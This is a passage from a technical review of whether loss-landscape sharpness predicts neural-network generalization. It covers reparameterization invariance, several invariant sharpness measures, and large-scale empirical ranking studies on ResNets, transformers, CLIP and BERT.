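where σ is the largest weight noise that the network tolerates, judged by its training accuracy. The fading of curvature therefore cannot distort σ. The logarithm and the 10 are small in these experiments, and the measure is roughly ‖w‖/(2σ√m). It is high when the tolerable noise is small compared with the weights.

The networks were trained on 10,000 examples, with a growing share of the labels corrupted. The table shows how sharpness changed under three training settings.

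| Optimizer and step size | Response to increasing label corruption |
|---|---|
| Adam, 0.01 | Rose steadily from about 3.6 to 4.7 |
| Adam, 0.001 | Followed a shallow U-shape around 8 |
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | Stayed nearly flat at 12 to 13 |

Only one setting gave the expected result. In that setting, corrupting the labels raised the measure by about 30%, but switching from Adam to SGD at the same step size roughly tripled it. A network trained with SGD on clean labels would therefore look more than two and a half times as complex as one trained with Adam on the most corrupted labels.

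A related measure centres the prior on the initial weights, as Dziugaite and Roy did. This measure increased strongly with label corruption under Adam but only mildly under SGD.

Neyshabur and colleagues also used SGD with momentum and a step size of 0.01 for the 2017 joint plots that separated true from random labels. But they scaled the noise partly to each weight's magnitude and plotted a whole curve for each network, while Zhang and Louis used equal noise on all weights and a single noise level. Because of these differences, the newer result doesn't directly contradict the older one, but it suggests that the joint measure's success depends on details of training and measurement that have little to do with the labels.

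Norms alone are no more reliable. Zhang and Louis measured the path norm in networks trained using SGD with momentum. At a step size of 0.001, the norm was between 10,000 and 100,000, and it fell as more labels were corrupted. At a step size of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose with corruption. With Adam, a tenfold change in step size also reversed the trend. Norms may therefore not separate true labels from random ones under other training settings as clearly as they did in 2017.

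Zhang and Louis object to measures that change a lot when switching optimizers hardly changes test error. They accept that different optimizers find different functions, and that a good measure should reflect this when the switch affects predictions.

They also compared datasets of different difficulty by training ResNet-50s on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same settings and various training set sizes. Test error was lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR-10, and it fell fastest with more data on MNIST. But the measure took almost the same values on all three datasets and fell at almost the same rate on each as the training set grew. This happened with both Adam and SGD.

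A measure that gives nearly the same value for MNIST and CIFAR-10 can't explain why the networks generalize so much better on MNIST. Comparing datasets is a harsher test than randomizing the labels of one dataset, though, because the images change as well as the labels, and a bound can be valid for several datasets without being equally tight for each. In the same study, a bound based on the functions a network can compute, rather than on its trained weights, did rise with label corruption and put the three datasets in the right order.

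## Can the same function be made sharp or flat at will?

Two networks that compute the same function make the same errors on new data, so any difference in their sharpness is unrelated to generalization. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that any ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function it computes.

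### Rescaling a ReLU network

Doubling the input of a ReLU unit doubles its output. So we can multiply one layer's weights by a positive number α and divide the next layer's weights by α without changing the network's function, a property called rescaling symmetry.

The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = b × ReLU(ax). Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target y = 1, and the loss is ½(f − 1)². For positive a the output is ab, so the network fits perfectly whenever ab = 1. There the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, so its trace is a² + b². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every x, but the trace is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second.

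| Weights (a, b) | Trace of the Hessian | Average rise in loss, noise with σ = 0.1 | Largest rise in loss within distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second network is about 50 times as sharp because its output weight is so small. A change of 0.1 can reduce that weight to zero, and the network then outputs zero for every input. Dinh and colleagues use the same idea to argue against worst-case sharpness in general. They shrink a layer until its norm equals the permitted size of the perturbation and enlarge the next layer to compensate. A permitted perturbation can then set the whole layer to zero, so the loss can rise at least to that of the best constant output. The argument also applies to Keskar's box, but they found no similar argument against his searches in random subspaces.

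For curvature, let H₁ and H₂ be the sums of the Hessian's diagonal entries for the two layers. After rescaling, the trace is

H₁/α² + α²H₂.

This grows without limit as α becomes very large or very small, but it never falls below 2√(H₁H₂). Rescaling can therefore make a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp but can flatten it only to a limit. In the example, that limit is 2, which the weights (1, 1) already reach.

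Counting sharp directions instead of measuring the sharpest one has the same problem. Dinh and colleagues prove that if the Hessian of a deep network has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can make at least r − n of the eigenvalues arbitrarily large.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's measure of flatness fails for a different reason. Dinh and colleagues interpret it as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays below some threshold, and prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum of a ReLU network. In the example, the loss is below 0.005 when ab is between 0.9 and 1.1. For a given a, this allows b to vary over an interval of width 0.2/a. The area of the region between a = 1 and a = A is therefore 0.2 × ln A, which grows without limit as A increases.

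A box around the weights has a finite volume, but rescaling changes that volume unless both layers have the same number of weights. For example, a network with 784 inputs, 600 hidden units and 10 outputs has 470,400 weights in the first layer and 6,000 in the second. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's doubles the tolerance of every first-layer weight and halves that of every second-layer weight. If the range of the weights is fixed, describing them then takes 464,400 fewer bits, although the function is the same.

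### What the argument leaves standing

This is consistent with the PAC-Bayes theorem, which holds for every choice of noisy weights at once. Someone who trains the network (10, 0.1) can rescale it to (1, 1) and use the better guarantee there. With a prior centred at zero and σ = 0.1, the KL divergence is 100 at (1, 1) and about 5,000 at (10, 0.1), so the sharp copy has a worse bound, though still a valid one.

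Dinh and colleagues trace the problem to the step from KL divergence to flatness. If we rescale the noise and the prior along with the weights, the KL divergence stays the same. Flatness changes because its definition fixes the size of the perturbation even when we rescale the weights.

A common reply is that real training does not produce such lopsided weights. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls the counterexamples pathological and argues that sharpness and test error seem strongly correlated in practice. The two-weight network partly supports this reply. When gradient descent takes very small steps, a² and b² change at the same rate, so a² − b² keeps its starting value. Training from equal positive weights ends at (1, 1), and only a very unequal start leads to (10, 0.1). But starting scales vary in normal practice, and in many modern networks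 ordinary training settings also change the scale.

### Two training schedules, one function

Normalization layers standardize the values inside a network, so multiplying the weights before them by a positive number c does not change the output. If this holds for all the trained weights together, the network is scale-invariant. Multiplying those weights by c then divides the Hessian of the loss by c², so a large enough c can make the Hessian arbitrarily small. Dinh and colleagues make a similar point about weight normalization, which stores the length and direction of each unit's weights separately. The vector that gives the direction can have any length, so every minimum can be made arbitrarily sharp or flat without changing the function.

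Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules can produce such copies. In a scale-invariant network, multiplying the weights by c divides the gradient by c. A training step must be c times as long to change the weights by the same proportion, so the learning rate must be c² times as large.

Let w(t) be the weights after t steps of SGD with a fixed step size and fixed weight decay, and let α be a number slightly below 1. In a second run, the step size grows by a factor of 1/α² at every step, and the weight decay shrinks exponentially to match. The second run's weights are exactly w(t)/α^t, so both runs compute the same function at every step. The theorem gives the exact schedule, including a correction at the first step, and also covers momentum.

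For plain SGD with a step size of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, α can be as low as 0.99995. After 100,000 steps, the second run's weights are about 148 times as large as the first run's, and the trace of its Hessian is about 22,000 times smaller.

Zhang and Louis trained a fully connected network on MNIST with increasing step sizes. The network had normalization after every hidden layer and a frozen output layer. When the step size grew faster, the test error stayed close to 10%, while path norms and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude.

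One of the PAC-Bayes measures is roughly ‖w‖/(2σ√m), where σ is the largest tolerable noise. In a fully scale-invariant network, σ grows in proportion to ‖w‖, so the ratio should stay constant. The frozen output layer may explain why the PAC-Bayes measures rise instead. No normalization follows this layer, so if it receives the same noise as the other layers, it limits σ while their weights keep growing. The rise would then result from using a single noise level for layers of very different scales.

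### Noise in proportion to each weight

Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness in 2021, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its own magnitude. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, give the definition as

adaptive sharpness = max L(w + v) − L(w), over all v such that Σᵢ (vᵢ/|wᵢ|)² ≤ ρ²,

where ρ sets the relative size of the perturbation. There is also an average version, in which weight wᵢ receives noise with standard deviation σ|wᵢ|. For small σ at a minimum, the average rise in loss is

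(σ²/2) × Σᵢ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ.

When rescaling multiplies a weight by ten, it divides the curvature in that direction by 100, so each product wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ stays the same. In the two-weight example, the sum is a²b² + b²a², which is 2 for both networks. The worst-case version is also the same for both, about 0.011 for ρ = 0.1.

Keskar's box, in which weight w can move by up to α(|w| + 1), is a partial version of this idea. With α = 0.001, the network (10, 0.1) is about nine times as sharp as (1, 1) in this box, compared with 50 times in a ball. The added 1 prevents full invariance. But adaptive sharpness omits the 1 and so never moves a weight that is exactly zero, which means it doesn't measure how much the loss depends on that weight.

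Da Silva and colleagues report that Kwon and colleagues found a positive correlation between adaptive sharpness and the generalization gap. The section on ranking networks by test error covers later comparisons by other groups.

### Choosing the noise by layer and by unit

Adaptive sharpness fixes in advance the relative amounts of noise added to different weights. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead derive these proportions from a PAC-Bayes bound. They thereby propose a way to combine sharpness with the norm of the weights, which Neyshabur and colleagues had left as an open question.

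Give each layer its own noise level s, and let the prior for that layer have the same spread. Let W be the norm of the layer's weights and H the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries for that layer. The noise raises the loss by about ½s²H, and the layer adds W²/(2s²) to the KL divergence. The bound that Tsuzuku and colleagues use divides the KL divergence by a constant c, so the layer contributes

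½s²H + W²/(2cs²).

The sum is smallest when s² = W/√(cH), where it equals W√H/√c. Since c is the same for all layers, networks can be compared by

matrix-normalized sharpness = Σ W√H, summed over the layers.

Rescaling multiplies W by α and divides √H by α, so their product stays the same. In the two-weight example, the sum is again 2 for both networks.

Like Dziugaite and Roy, Tsuzuku and colleagues choose the prior's spread from a fixed set of values, here all positive floating-point numbers. With 32-bit numbers, this choice adds at most about 22 to the KL divergence for each layer, however many weights the layer has.

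This measure still fails when we rescale individual units. Suppose two hidden units have incoming weights a₁ and a₂ and outgoing weights b₁ and b₂, and the correct output at x = 1 is 2. With all four weights equal to 1, the matrix-normalized sharpness is 4. If we change (a₁, b₁) to (10, 0.1) and (a₂, b₂) to (0.1, 10), the function stays the same, but both layers now have a norm of about 10 and the measure rises to 200.02. Adaptive sharpness is unaffected, since Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ is 4 both before and after.

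Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that bounds based on the norms of whole weight matrices, including the spectrally normalized margin bound, have the same weakness. Their final measure, normalized sharpness, gives each weight a noise variance equal to the product of one number for its row in the weight matrix and one for its column. A 1,000 by 1,000 layer needs 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The evidence for the measure is the random-label test described earlier.

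### Perturbing features instead of weights

Petzka and colleagues introduced relative flatness in 2021. As da Silva and colleagues describe it, the theory splits the generalization gap into two parts. One depends on how well the training examples represent the data, and the other on how well the network tolerates changes in its features, the values that a layer receives from the layer before.

A change in the features is equivalent to a change in the weights. If a layer with weight matrix W receives features h, and a matrix A changes them to h + ρAh, then

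W(h + ρAh) = (W + ρWA)h.

The equivalent change in the weights, ρWA, is proportional to the weights themselves, which provides the invariance. If A is a random rotation, the average rise in loss at a minimum is proportional to

Σ (wₛ · wₜ) × tr Hₛₜ, summed over all pairs of units s and t in the layer,

where wₛ is the list of weights into unit s, and Hₛₜ is the block of the Hessian for the weights into units s and t. For the first layer of the network with two hidden units, this sum is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)², which is 4 both before and after rescaling the units.

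According to *Rényi Sharpness*, Petzka and colleagues showed that relative flatness correlates with generalization. Da Silva and colleagues cite later work in which relative flatness did better than traditional sharpness.

### The shape of the spectrum

Rényi sharpness removes the scale of the curvature altogether. It takes the eigenvalues of the Hessian for one layer and divides each by their sum, which gives a list of positive fractions pᵢ that add up to 1. It then measures how unevenly the total is spread:

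Rényi sharpness = −(1/(1 − k)) × ln Σᵢ pᵢᵏ,

where k is a positive number other than 1, called the order. The measure is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, which cancels in the fractions.

Earlier we compared a network with curvature 100 in one direction and 0.01 in a hundred others to one with curvature 1 in all 101, so both had a trace of 101. If we treat each network as a single layer, the Rényi sharpness of order 0.5 is −1.38 for the first and −4.62 for the second, so the second counts as flatter. But if we multiply all the second network's curvatures by 1,000, its Rényi sharpness stays at −4.62, even though the same noise now increases the loss 1,000 times as much. The measure therefore ignores real differences in overall sharpness as well as arbitrary ones.

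Its invariance is also narrower than that of normalized sharpness. The proof only covers rescaling whole layers, and only when the measure uses one layer's Hessian at a time. Rescaling a single unit can change the ratios of the eigenvalues.

The experiments used ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, varying the step size, optimizer and amount of weight decay. Rényi sharpness ranked networks by generalization gap better than the other measures tested, including the trace and adaptive sharpness.

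However, the main results use whichever order k gave the highest correlation with the generalization gap, which favours the measure. The competing measures based on perturbations had a similar advantage, because the study tried 13 perturbation sizes for each. The paper also gives a rule that sets k below 1 when the important eigenvalues form separate clusters and above 1 otherwise. This rule agreed with the best order in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A fairer test would use the rule to fix k before looking at the generalization gaps.

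### Transformers have more symmetries

Da Silva and colleagues argue that the problem is larger in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer's attention layers compute how relevant each piece of the input is to each other piece. They convert every piece into a query vector, using a weight matrix Q, and a key vector, using a matrix K, and score each pair by the dot product of the two. The scores depend only on the product QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing Q with QA⁻¹ and K with KAᵀ leaves the product unchanged:

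QA⁻¹(KAᵀ)ᵀ = QA⁻¹AKᵀ = QKᵀ.

The two other matrices that produce the layer's output have the same symmetry. In a layer with a single set of square matrices, half the directions in weight space are redundant. Practical layers use several sets of smaller matrices, called heads, which reduces the redundant share to about 4% with 12 heads.

Adaptive sharpness does not correct for this, because A can mix weights together as well as rescale them. Suppose the query and key weights are both (1, 0), the layer outputs their dot product, and the target is 1, with the same squared loss as before. Then Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ is 2. Some choice of A converts these weights into query weights (10, 10) and key weights (10, −9.9), whose dot product is also 1, but the sum is now 39,602.

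Geodesic sharpness corrects for all of these symmetries. It measures the length of a perturbation in a way that is the same for every equivalent copy of the network, and it excludes perturbations along the symmetries, which only turn one copy into another. It then moves the weights along geodesics, the curved equivalents of straight lines under this definition of length, and takes the largest rise in loss.

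In the two-weight example, increasing a and decreasing b by the same proportion leaves the output unchanged to first order. The remaining direction multiplies both weights by the same factor. Along a geodesic in this direction, the factor goes from 1 to e^s, so the output becomes e^(2s) whether the weights start at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). For a perturbation of size 0.1, the loss rises by 0.0115 along the geodesic and by 0.0107 along the straight line that adaptive sharpness uses. If we correct only for the rescaling of individual weights and ignore the curvature of the path, geodesic sharpness becomes adaptive sharpness.

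Da Silva and colleagues tested the measure on three groups of models:

- 50 "diagonal" networks, which multiply each input xᵢ by a product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ, and add up the results
- 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, each fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings
- 35 versions of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another

The table shows rank correlations with the generalization gap, or with the test loss for the diagonal networks. Each correlation is the share of model pairs that the two quantities rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The two geodesic versions define length differently, but both have the required invariance.

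| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, first version | Geodesic, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Geodesic sharpness has the stronger correlation in all three rows, but the correlation is negative in two of them. On ImageNet, the sharper of two models had the smaller generalization gap in about 85% of pairs. The positive correlation on MNLI is weaker, and the gaps there range only from about 10.2 to 10.8 percentage points. Da Silva and colleagues accept that the measure is of limited use for prediction until someone can explain when the sign changes.

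*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) applies a similar idea to networks with one hidden layer. It treats all equivalent weight settings as a single point and measures curvature between such points. The experiments use networks whose units square their inputs, so a single symmetric matrix describes the whole function. The construction requires that no unit is switched off and no two units compute the same feature, and very wide networks may violate both conditions.

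### Curvature relative to the Fisher matrix

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, aim for the widest invariance of all. They use the Fisher information matrix G, which describes how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to changes in the weights. To compute it, draw labels from the network's own predictions, differentiate the logarithm of each label's probability with respect to the weights, and average the outer products of these derivatives. Then

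Fisher-based sharpness = tr(G⁻¹H).

At a minimum of the loss, any smooth, invertible change of coordinates transforms G and H in the same way, so the change cancels in the trace. This result covers rescaling, mixing within attention layers, and coordinate changes unrelated to the architecture.

But the measure may remove too much. If H equals G, then G⁻¹H is the identity matrix, and its trace is the number of weights. This happens with the squared loss when the network fits every training example perfectly. The Hessian is then the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ, and so is the Fisher matrix if we treat the output as the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. Every perfectly fitted network of a given size would have the same sharpness, whatever its test error. (With more weights than the data can determine, G has no inverse. A generalized inverse gives the rank of G instead, which is 1 for both two-weight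 networks.)

For cross-entropy with two classes, H and G differ by a term that contains ∇²M, the second derivatives of the margin. Only that term can distinguish which of two equally large networks is flatter. For a linear classifier the term is zero, so the comparison reduces to the number of weights.

The full matrix is too large to invert, so Ahmed and colleagues compute Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ/(Gᵢᵢ + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Where H equals G, each term becomes Hᵢᵢ/(Hᵢᵢ + ε), which closely resembles the effective dimensionality that Maddox and colleagues used. The constant lets the measure distinguish between networks again, but it brings back the dependence on scale. With ε = 0.01, the sum is 1.98 for the weights (1, 1) and 1.50 for (10, 0.1), so the second copy now looks flatter even though its trace is larger. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate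 is only approximately invariant.

They tested it on a fully connected network for MNIST and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with two optimizers and a range of batch sizes and step sizes. They report that it tracks generalization in ways the ordinary trace does not, and that it scales with the step size divided by the batch size, as their theory predicts. This prediction implies that smaller batches lead to sharper minima, which is hard to reconcile with Keskar's results.

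The theory also assumes that G is invertible and that the training loss is exactly zero at every minimum. With cross-entropy, zero loss means the network gives every training label probability 1, which makes the Fisher matrix on the training inputs zero.

### Is invariance enough?

A measure that changes while the function stays the same can't be a reliable guide to test error, but avoiding this problem doesn't make a measure reliable. Every transformation in this section leaves the number of weights unchanged, yet that number can be the same for a network that predicts well and one that memorized random labels.

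Zhang and Louis scored the instability of complexity measures by comparing pairs of training runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point, on two datasets and three architectures. A measure based on the largest tolerable noise typically differed by a factor of 1.52 between paired runs. Scaling the noise to each weight's magnitude reduced the factor to 1.27. When the measure was the number of weights, the factor was exactly 1. They conclude that stability is necessary for a useful measure but does not explain generalization.

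Requiring invariance also leaves many measures to choose from. Adaptive, normalized and geodesic sharpness each give (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) the same value, but they can differ on which of two functions is sharper. Choosing one requires a further reason to expect it to predict test error.

The diagonal networks show how an invariant measure can rank networks incorrectly. For a network that fits its data perfectly, and under a simplifying assumption about the inputs, da Silva and colleagues show that the first version of geodesic sharpness is proportional to the largest squared coefficient, (uᵢvᵢ)², which rescaling uᵢ and vᵢ does not change. But in their experiment, 90% of the true coefficients were zero. A network that finds the few inputs that matter needs large coefficients for them and looks sharp, while one that wrongly spreads the effect over many inputs looks flat. This probably explains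 at least part of the negative correlation. If the true relationship depended a little on every input, the same measure might rank the networks correctly.

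## How well does sharpness rank trained networks by test error?

Testing how well a measure ranks networks requires training many of them and comparing the measure with their test errors. Large comparisons appeared in 2019, 2020 and 2023, each less favourable to sharpness than the one before. A 2025 study instead examined how much a measure varies among networks with the same test error.

### One training setting at a time

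In 2019, Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks for *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* and tested over 40 complexity measures on them. The main analysis uses 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The rest are networks trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and repeats with new random seeds.

Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven training settings and tried all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. The settings were batch size, step size, weight decay, depth, width, the optimizer, and the amount of dropout, which switches off units at random during training.

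A measure can do well on an ordinary rank correlation over all pairs of networks by capturing one strong effect. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure would reach a correlation of 0.362 if it ranked networks perfectly by depth and ordered equally deep networks at random.

They therefore vary one of the seven settings at a time and hold the other six fixed, which gives 729 groups of three networks for each setting. They compute the rank correlation within each group, average it over the groups, and then average the results for the seven settings. The depth-only measure now scores only 0.11. A score of 0.4 means that a measure ranks about 70% of the pairs within these groups correctly.

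| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, changes scaled to each weight's magnitude | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness combined with the norm (original) | 0.398 |
| Tolerance to random noise combined with the norm (original) | 0.360 |
| Tolerance to random noise, scaled to each weight's magnitude | 0.315 |
| Path norm | 0.311 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.052 |
| Number of weights | −0.154 |
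| Distance from the initial weights | −0.341 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.434 |

The two original measures are roughly the norm of the weights divided by the largest perturbation that keeps training error below 10%. The scaled versions leave out the norm and let each weight change in proportion to its own magnitude. Leaving out the norm makes little difference, moving the worst-case score from 0.398 to 0.406 and the random-noise score from 0.360 to 0.346. Scaling then raises the worst-case score to 0.516 but lowers the random-noise score to 0.315. With random noise, scaling raises the score for networks of different depths from 0.20 to 0.90 but lowers the score for weight decay from 0.61 to 0.15.

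To put the best sharpness measure's score of 0.516 in context, Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true generalization gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. That ranking scored 0.487. On SVHN, the same sharpness measure scored 0.517.

Results differ greatly between settings, which the averages do not show. The next table compares worst-case sharpness with rules of thumb, such as expecting smaller gaps from larger steps, smaller batches and more dropout.

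| Setting that varies | Rule of thumb | Worst-case sharpness, scaled | Worst-case sharpness, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Dropout | 0.97 | 0.15 | −0.36 |
| Step size | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Depth | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Optimizer | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Width | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

More dropout almost always reduced the gap, but the scaled measure barely reflected this, and the original measure ranked most pairs of networks with different dropout in the wrong order. For step size and weight decay, sharpness did about as well as the rule of thumb, so it may only indicate which settings someone used. For example, a larger step size could reduce both sharpness and the gap without either affecting the other.

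Jiang and colleagues tried to test this by comparing pairs of networks. They measured how much knowing which network is sharper reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap, when up to two training settings are already known, and took the result for the least favourable choice of settings. Scaled worst-case sharpness removed 5.4% of the remaining uncertainty, and the original version removed 2.2%. For comparison, the true gap, with random errors of 5 percentage points added, removed 5.0%. These results are much weaker evidence of a causal link than the score of 0.516 suggests. The test also gives the same result if a measure's rankings are reversed, so one measure based on spectral norms reached 5.6% even though it ranks most pairs the wrong way round.

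In 2019, these results made sharpness look like the most promising kind of measure. But in 2026, Cheng and colleagues described the same values, 0.360 and 0.398, as showing limited consistency. They suggested that merging sharpness and the norm into one number may lose information, a possibility examined in a later section.

### Success in every setting

A score of 0.516 means that the measure ranks about 24% of pairs incorrectly. The same average could come from a measure that is wrong about a quarter of the time under every setting, or from one that is always right under three quarters of the settings and always wrong under the rest. In the second case, something else must determine the gap under the settings where the measure fails, so the measure can't be the general explanation.

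For this reason, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory should be judged by its worst prediction. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the width, depth, step size and training set size. Each comparison was between two configurations that differed in one respect, such as having two layers or three. They trained each configuration with ten random seeds, which gave 100 pairs of networks per comparison. They then calculated how often a measure ranked a pair incorrectly, giving more weight to pairs with a larger difference in the gap. A measure's score is its error rate in its worst comparison.

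One study tested 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of trained networks. Every measure ranked all the pairs incorrectly in at least one group of pairs. Judged by its worst group, no measure is better than a coin flip, including those that did well on average.

This standard is severe because a measure fails if it does badly in just one of the many comparisons. But chance is unlikely to explain the failures, since Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the difference in the gap was too small to measure reliably. They also report the error rate that each measure stays below in 90% of comparisons. By that milder standard, some measures were fairly reliable on SVHN alone.

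The failures depend on what changes:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. Some bounds based on norms rose instead, mostly for shallow and narrow networks.
- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. One based on tolerance to scaled noise did well when depth went from three to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.
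- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons had a measurable difference in the gap, and every measure failed badly in at least one of them.
- **Step size.** Measures based on norms did better than the others.

The last result seems to contradict the 2019 study, where sharpness was particularly good at ranking networks trained with different step sizes. But the two studies used different ranges of settings, and most of Jiang's networks used dropout, while none of these did. Jiang and colleagues also kept comparisons that were too close to call, so their low scores for width may partly reflect noise. Both studies found that tolerance to noise and the path norm did fairly well on average and that measures based on spectral norms did badly.

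### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Both studies used small convolutional networks trained from scratch on small images. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on more modern networks, mainly transformers. It compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, which should make them easier to rank.

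Two hypotheses about sharpness and test error have been tested. The strong one is that they are highly correlated. The weak one is that the flattest networks generalize well, even if some sharp ones do too. The weak hypothesis fits the theory better, because a sharpness-based generalization bound only limits the error of flat networks.

The main measure is the largest rise in loss on batches of 256 training examples when each weight w can change by at most ρ|w|, where ρ is a small number such as 0.002. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed it with both the network's usual scores and normalized scores, which Tsuzuku and colleagues used to remove the effect of confidence. The table gives rank correlations with test error for one value of ρ per group of models. The correlations would be positive if flatter networks had lower error.

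| Models | Tested on | Usual scores | Normalized scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | −0.42 | 0.08 |
| Vision transformers pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet | ImageNet | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| 72 CLIP models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The same CLIP models | ImageNet-R | −0.51 | −0.39 |
| The same CLIP models | ImageNet-A | −0.58 | −0.41 |
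| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | −0.36 | 0.30 |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | −0.68 | −0.20 |

ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Among the CLIP models, the flatter of two networks usually did worse on these datasets, although many researchers had expected flat networks to perform better under such changes in the data.

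Test errors in the first group ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, so too little variation in test error can't explain the results for that group. Normalized sharpness mainly separated networks trained with dropout, or with a related method that skips whole layers at random, from networks trained with neither, but test error did not differ in the same way between them. The weak hypothesis also failed, because networks pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet had lower test error than those trained only on the standard version, but similar or higher sharpness.

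For the 56 transformers trained on ImageNet, the average rise in loss under random noise, computed with normalized scores, had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.46 with test error at all three noise levels. But the same measure had a correlation of −0.11 to −0.25 for the transformers with extra pre-training. With the usual scores, the correlation fell as low as −0.55 even for the first group. Changing ρ can also reverse the sign. For the ResNets with their usual scores, the correlation between worst-case sharpness and test error rose from −0.36 at ρ = 0.001 to 0.26 at ρ = 0.008. Someone who had already seen the test errors could choose a version of sharpness that correlated positively with them in many groups of models, but no single version did so in every group.

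### Sharpness and step size

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 to check whether the failures on ImageNet were due to the larger dataset, the transformer architecture, or networks that had not fully fitted their training data. They kept only networks with a training error of at most 1%. They varied the step size, whether training altered the images, whether it blended pairs of images (mixup), and how strongly it searched for flat minima.

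Among ResNets trained with the same image augmentation, and either all with or all without mixup, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was weak or negative because sharpness did not reflect how augmentation and mixup affected test error. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within these groups. Many had the same test error although their sharpness differed by a factor of ten.

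Larger steps did lead to flatter networks, especially within the groups. We would expect this for ordinary sharpness from the stability argument described earlier, since gradient descent with large steps can't settle in a narrow valley. Adaptive sharpness behaved similarly.

This can explain why the correlation changes sign. When a network trains from scratch, larger steps produce flatter networks and often improve generalization, so flatter networks tend to have lower test error. Fine-tuning instead starts with a network that has already learned useful features. CLIP, for example, learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, and its features work well on drawings and unusual photographs. Larger steps still produce flatter networks, but they also change these features more, which makes the networks worse on such images.

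It also affects how to interpret the 2019 scores. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that batch size, momentum and, in networks with normalization, weight decay influence the amount of noise in SGD, as step size does. A study that varies all of them therefore largely tests the same effect several times. Three of Jiang's seven settings are of this kind, and the best sharpness measure scored between 0.57 and 0.76 on them.

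A better test would keep all these settings the same. The BERT models come close to this, because they differ only in the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Their errors on MNLI were too similar for a correlation to mean much. But on one part of HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on superficial shortcuts, their error ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlations between the worst-case measures and this error were between −0.24 and −0.09. So with the step size fixed, sharpness was almost no use for identifying the models that had learned the task properly.

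*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) followed up on the CLIP result by studying mixtures of an original CLIP model and a fine-tuned one, made by taking weighted averages of their weights. It reports that the sharpness of the whole network again did not predict how well these mixtures handle unfamiliar images, but sharpness measured layer by layer did. This suggests that a single number for the whole network may leave out useful information, although the evidence covers only one family of models.

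### Why no single version works everywhere

Andriushchenko and colleagues also used the diagonal networks described earlier. With suitably scaled noise and an assumption about the inputs, adaptive sharpness at a perfect fit depends only on the coefficients uᵢvᵢ. Average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of their absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is proportional to the largest absolute value.

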